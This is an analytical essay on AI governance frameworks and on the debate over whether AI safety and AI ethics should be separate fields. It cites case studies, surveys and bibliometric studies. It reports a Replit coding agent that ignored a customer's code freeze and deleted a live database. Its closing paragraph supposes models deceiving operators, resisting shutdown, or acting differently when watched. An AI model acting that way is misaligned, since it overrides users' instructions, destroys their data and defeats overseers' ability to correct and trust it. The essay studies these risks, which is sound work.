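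The British security code would have helped much less. It recommends checking logs during maintenance to make sure a model still produces the desired outputs, which might have revealed the excess flags, but it does not require comparing results for women and men or for Dutch and foreign applicants. The EU code and the company frameworks would not have applied, because Smart Check was a small, single-purpose model with no dangerous capabilities.

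The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which would probably cover a model like this one. Developers have to examine their training data for bias, and public bodies have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. These duties come at the right stages and might have made the city examine more groups. But a 2026 amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect.

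A safety case might have exposed the data problem most clearly, because the city would have had to write down its assumption that new applications resembled the old cases. The main claim, that Smart Check was acceptably fair, would have been harder to write because the city and its residents would first have had to agree on what "acceptably fair" meant.

### The coding agent under each framework

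The British code was written to stop attackers, but it contains the rules most likely to have prevented Replit's accident. It was published almost six months before the agent deleted Lemkin's database. The table shows how five of its provisions relate to the case.

| Provision | Phase | Status in the code | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant only the permissions the system needs | Design | Required | Could have prevented the deletion |
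| Support human oversight with technical measures | Design | Required | Could have made the code freeze enforceable |
| Keep a separate environment for development | Development | Required | Unclear, because it concerns work on the AI system and not customers' apps |
| Make sure a known good state can be restored | Development | Recommended | Replit could already do this |
| Log system and user actions | Maintenance | Required | Would have helped explain the deletion afterwards |

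The rule on permissions is open to interpretation, because Replit could have claimed that an agent that builds apps has to change databases and therefore needs full access. But the code also requires a risk assessment of those permissions, and an assessor should have asked what would happen if the agent misused them. Together, this requirement and the rule on human oversight suggest using separate databases, which Replit introduced after the accident.

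NIST's framework would have addressed the same fault during testing. Before release, an organisation should show that its system can "fail safely", particularly when it goes beyond the limits of its knowledge. A tester might have returned empty results to the agent's database queries, as happened to Lemkin, and watched what it did next. But rare failures are easy to miss. If an agent tries to delete live data once in 10,000 sessions, the chance that 1,000 test sessions will include no such attempt is:

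(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%

A team could therefore test the agent in good faith, find no problems and release it with full access. NIST also asks for a way to deactivate a system that doesn't behave as intended, but this helps only if someone can react in time, and the later accident with the backups took nine seconds.

The EU code would have done little. Its duties apply to the company that develops the underlying model, not to one that builds a coding service with it, and the law behind them took effect about two weeks after the deletion. The harms the code addresses are also far larger than the loss of one customer's database, which the customer then recovered. The company frameworks would not have applied either, because deleting a database takes only a command that any programmer knows.

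A safety case for Replit's agent would have had to explain why a customer could rely on a code freeze. The evidence would have been that the agent usually followed instructions, and a reviewer could have asked what would stop the agent if it ignored the freeze.

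## Whether safety should be kept separate from ethics

NIST gives safety and fairness separate tests but expects one organisation to carry out both. Researchers disagree about whether the two should also belong to one field, with the same conferences, funders and advisers to government. They disagree partly about what "safety" should mean, partly about which harms deserve the most effort, and partly about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is. People often mix these questions up, and a dispute over the definition of "safety" may really be about funding.

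### How the word widened

Fearnley and Habli explain the history of the word using "concept creep", which the psychologist Nick Haslam described in 2016 as the tendency of words for harm to cover more and more. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a more powerful child. Psychologists later applied it to adults at work and to messages online. Haslam called this spread to new kinds of harm horizontal creep. Psychologists also applied it to single or unintended acts, and he called this spread to milder harms vertical creep.

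Engineers limited "safety" to protection from harm to health, property and the environment, but the term has since expanded to cover both new kinds of harm and milder ones. The new kinds include systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The milder harms are to mental health. Engineers counted severe psychological injury, but some researchers now want safety tests to cover a chatbot's effect on its users' emotional wellbeing. The engineers' definition included neither injustice nor extinction, so neither side of the present dispute can claim to use the word as engineers did.

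Fearnley and Habli think the technology itself drove much of this change. An older control system followed fixed rules and did one job, which limited the harm it could do, but a chatbot that talks to millions of people can affect their moods and beliefs.

A wider meaning of safety encourages companies to look for more kinds of harm and to notice how those harms interact. It could also improve safety cases, because a developer has to state which harms a case covers and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. But a field responsible for every kind of harm may not address any of them well. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley Declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". A vague definition also makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

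### Separate names for separate problems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, thinks it was a mistake to widen the definition of AI safety. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes him as wanting "different names" for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' loans fair. He thinks it is usually wiser to "think about different problems differently".

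The two problems do need different work. A researcher who studies unfair lending needs applicants' records, comparisons between groups and knowledge of discrimination law, while one who studies loss of control needs to find out whether a model deceives the people who oversee it. Mistakes also have different consequences. A bank can correct an unfair model and compensate the people it turned away, but nobody could correct a mistake that caused human extinction. Learning from failures is therefore a reasonable way to make lending fairer, but it would not work for preventing extinction.

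Albergotti also points out that the US agency that protects workers from injury does not have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions. He expected a broad definition of safety to expose work on weapons to political fights over diversity. The British and American governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, which gives this prediction some support. But the UK institute kept its work on loss of control, so the dispute over bias did not end all other safety work.

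However, safety and ethics can have different names without being separate fields. Heart disease and cancer have different specialists, but they train in the same medical schools. Yudkowsky's two examples also have unusually little in common. A car that detects wheelchair users less reliably than other pedestrians is both dangerous and unfair, and a strict division would leave part of the problem to people who never see the test results. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risk, suggested simply naming the concern, such as deepfakes. That would remove much of the confusion, regardless of who works on it.

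Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the word "safety" to stop efforts to prevent human extinction, but he offered no evidence about their motives. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says that early research on safe algorithms always used a broad definition and that the UK institute narrowed it. Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade the term was used by a small group worried about catastrophe, while people who studied bias saw themselves as working in another field. Nelson and Albergotti may be describing different groups, and the word's history doesn't determine how best to use it today.

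### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. They compare this definition with two narrower ones, one that limits the field to catastrophes and another that limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They think a good definition should explain what existing safety research has in common and help to reduce harm.

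Both narrow definitions leave out work that most people already call AI safety. Research on how models calculate their answers applies to present systems as much as to future ones, so it is not specifically about catastrophe. Philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power does not use engineering methods. A narrow definition can also hide causes that different harms share. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both.

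In their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects by how much harm they are expected to prevent. The second considers only projects about catastrophe, and the third considers only engineering projects. The second and third reject some projects before comparing them, so they will probably prevent less harm than the first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate ethics and safety teams, and that research in both areas should appear at the same conferences.

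One worry about ending the separation between safety and ethics is that work on preventing catastrophes would lose out. Opponents of the separation answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it often would not.

This answer assumes that somebody can make the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by one in a million. Its expected benefit is 1,000 lives. If the true reduction is one in 100 million, the benefit is 10 lives, and no experiment today could distinguish the two. Another project at the same cost prevents 50,000 unfair loan refusals. The funder has to guess the first project's benefit and then weigh deaths against loan refusals, with no agreed method for doing so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves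 say that work on existing systems is much easier to assess, so a committee that means to judge by merit could favour whatever it can measure. Protected budgets for catastrophic risks and for people with little political influence are two ways to guard against this.

Even their broad definition leaves out ethical questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and explanations that people deserve for their own sake. The Participation Council's objection in Amsterdam was partly about what a city may do to people who ask for help, which a team that worked only on reducing harm could miss.

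### Standards that companies set for themselves

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the policy research organisation AI Now Institute, object to the catastrophic-risk sense of safety for nearly the opposite reason. They want the word to keep its engineering meaning. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is mainly about military AI, where a mistake about whether a system is safe can kill soldiers and civilians.

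On this account, safety work has to begin with how much risk society will accept. Its model is Chauncey Starr, who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found the analysis of risk in nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly equal to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy a technical expert should calculate a risk and let others decide whether to accept it.

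AI companies' frameworks now set both the safety thresholds and the tests. Khlaaf and Myers West call the result "safety revisionism", in which familiar terms acquire weaker meanings. In engineering, a safety case shows that a system meets a target already set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to help set the target. Other companies claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe, but they give no probability and do not define "catastrophe". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds, whereas an AI red team may only look for harmful outputs. An official who understands these terms in their older sense could approve a system in the belief that it had passed tests that nobody carried out.

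The complaint about vague thresholds is convincing, and anyone who fears a catastrophe has reason to share it. Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they blame weaker standards and hasty adoption on speculation about existential risk, together with the idea of an arms race with China. Companies have commercial reasons to write their own rules whatever anyone believes about extinction. Some people who fear extinction also oppose hasty adoption, such as Yudkowsky, who has written that governments might have to order airstrikes on data centres.

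Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss as speculative many of the dangerous abilities that companies test for. They made this argument in April 2025, and it became harder to defend a year later, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. Their definition of safety would also exclude an unfair loan, so critics of defining safety as catastrophic risk do not all want the same definition instead.

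### Whether warnings about extinction divert attention

Many critics from AI ethics argue that talk of future catastrophe takes attention away from people AI is harming now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made this argument and, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. The researcher Timnit Gebru has pointed out that some of the people giving these warnings also invest heavily in AI companies.

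In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) give a simple version of the argument that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to an unlikely future disaster cannot help people who face discrimination today. Companies may also gain from warnings about such disasters. A promise about a future superintelligence costs a company little this year, while a rule against biased hiring software could force it to change a product it already sells.

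*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) checks each step of a longer version of the argument, in which warnings of existential risk increase investment and let technology executives dominate the debate. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the alarm. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did academics and politicians. One co-author works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. The paper shows that critics have not proved these links, but it does not rule them out.

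*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the effect of these narratives on the public. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated harms on up to three scales: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were in the next ten years and how much they would matter.

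The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with the control group. The researchers did not use every scale in every experiment.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
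| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and did not consistently make them less worried about anything else. Participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The team had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few striking results could easily occur by chance, and this one did not reappear in June. The June estimate has a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so it is consistent with a small diversion effect but not with one as large as in May.

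These results are evidence against the idea that frightening headlines distract people from bias or misinformation. But participants read five headlines only once, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. The scales in the table also let participants rate every harm as serious, whereas a minister with limited time or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to political agendas, funding or regulators' attention.

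Some events fit the diversion argument at that level. The EU's code and the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* both reduced or dropped coverage of bias but kept loss of control. There were other reasons for both changes, though, and examples like these cannot show what would have happened without the warnings about extinction.

Warnings about catastrophe may not be the best way to win support for work on catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that concern rises when campaigners talk about more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If this is right, people who fear extinction can serve their own cause by taking present harms seriously.

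### How far apart the two fields are

Two large studies have measured how separate the fields are. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442.

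Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to label each paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both (9.5% of papers). They labeled authors the same way, using all of each author's papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within a group. Their figures imply that about half of the ties would have been within a group if the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, so the preference for one's own group is strong.

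The separation between safety and ethics authors is probably weaker than the 83.1% figure implies. Pure safety authors have written only pure safety papers, and pure ethics authors only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. Yet the published percentages imply that about 17% of ties crossed between the groups. The calculation therefore seems to have placed mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, on one side or the other. Co-authors also share a paper whose keywords count towards both their labels, which makes them look more alike than they may be.

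The keywords sort papers only roughly. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list matched 91% of the safety papers but also 41% of papers on other subjects. The ethics list matched 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the others. The language model removed many irrelevant papers, and its decisions agreed closely with those of two human checkers, but the remaining papers' labels still depended on the keywords. "Testing" and "explainability" are both on the safety list, so a paper about testing a hiring system for bias could easily count as mixed.

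Other results from the same study suggest a less sharp division. A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the team shuffled the field labels at random. But chains of that length connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. The top 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the fields, but the figure was already 52.9% with shuffled labels, and in most sciences a few people write with a great many others.

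*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's field. The 1,775 ethics papers came from the two main ethics conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 research groups and individual authors. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly the paper discussed the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it combined the concerns of both fields). A score of 3 or 4 counted as high.

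| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers fell under disengagement. Only about 26 ethics papers and six safety papers fell under confrontation. The difference between the fields is statistically significant, but these counts are so small that reclassifying a few papers would noticeably change the ratio.

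"Disengagement" is a misleading name for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper about a technical fault that never mentions ethics receives the same label. Most papers on heart disease do not discuss cancer, and that is not a refusal. The study does not compare these fields with other neighbouring fields, so it cannot show whether 95.4% is unusually high.

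The grading was also uncertain. The researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's, using a measure on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly reflect how persuasive those reasons were. Only 100 of the checked papers were sampled at random from the disengaged group. Even if the model had classified all 100 correctly, it could still have missed about 100 engaged papers in the rest of that group, and the study found only 163.

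Both studies support the conclusion that most researchers specialise and write with others in their speciality. Neither shows that the fields are hostile to each other. Both collections leave out arguments on social media and in interviews, where most of the hostility probably is.

### Problems that both fields already study

Safety and ethics researchers often work on the same problem without knowing it. Both study why a model produced a particular answer. Ethics researchers want explanations that a rejected applicant can use, while safety researchers want to monitor and control what the model does. Both also study how systems perform in unfamiliar conditions after release. Usually, safety researchers measure the loss of accuracy and ethics researchers measure the loss of fairness. Amsterdam's Smart Check lost both accuracy and fairness.

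Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on such problems, without asking either field to adopt the other's philosophy. They suggest, among other things, studying how safeguards interfere with each other. They cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would count such a model as a success. Joint technical work of this kind is rare. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making models robust, for example against attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

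Concern about catastrophic risk is also a reason for joint work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods left a society unable to agree on basic facts, it might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper describes possible mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are.

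Joint work cannot remove every conflict between safety and ethics. Publishing a model's weights limits the power of a few large companies, which matters to many ethics researchers, but it also prevents the developer from withdrawing a dangerous model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that cooperation can hide disagreement and that open confrontation is sometimes more useful.

Combining the two fields also faces practical obstacles. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least often. Researchers in every discipline surveyed said that lack of time and money limited their studies of how AI affects people. One interviewee said that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, and another interviewee had to abandon a study of people using AI that would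 have cost $300,000. Interviewees from different backgrounds thought the fields' goals were compatible, and 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference for both fields, which probably attracts people who already favour cooperation. Even in this sample, one participant found attempts to bridge the fields superficial, and another said that "the safety groups have money and presence".

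### What evidence would change minds

Researchers could test which definition of "safety" causes the fewest mistakes, though no experiment can show which one is true. They could show a report on "AI safety" to officials and ask them which harms they think it covers. If many officials wrongly assume that it covers discrimination, the report's writers should list the harms on the first page, whichever definition they prefer. Researchers could also test Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to merge safety and ethics teams by comparing companies that have joint teams with similar companies that have separate ones. If the companies with joint teams missed fewer serious harms before release, Yudkowsky's case for separation would support using separate terms but not separate teams.

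Disagreement about priorities is partly about values. Two people can accept the same estimates and still differ over whether to spend money on an injustice that is certain or on a small chance of an enormous disaster. Elected bodies can decide that openly, as Starr wanted, but data cannot settle it. Whether one cause takes money from the other is an empirical question. A researcher could follow grants, jobs and parliamentary time before and after prominent warnings about extinction, and compare funders that responded to the warnings with similar ones that did not. If spending on bias fell only among funders that responded, the argument that the warnings divert money would be much stronger. If it grew at the same rate in both groups, critics would have to look for another cause of neglect.

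The largest factual disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. In its own survey, the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving randomly chosen experts the best arguments on both sides and measuring their estimates before and after.

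That would show what persuades experts, but not whether they are right. Sceptics should be more concerned if a released model repeatedly deceived its operators or resisted being shut down without researchers having set it up to do so. People who expect a catastrophe should be reassured if highly capable agents worked under close monitoring for several years without behaving this way, though less so if the agents could tell when somebody was watching.
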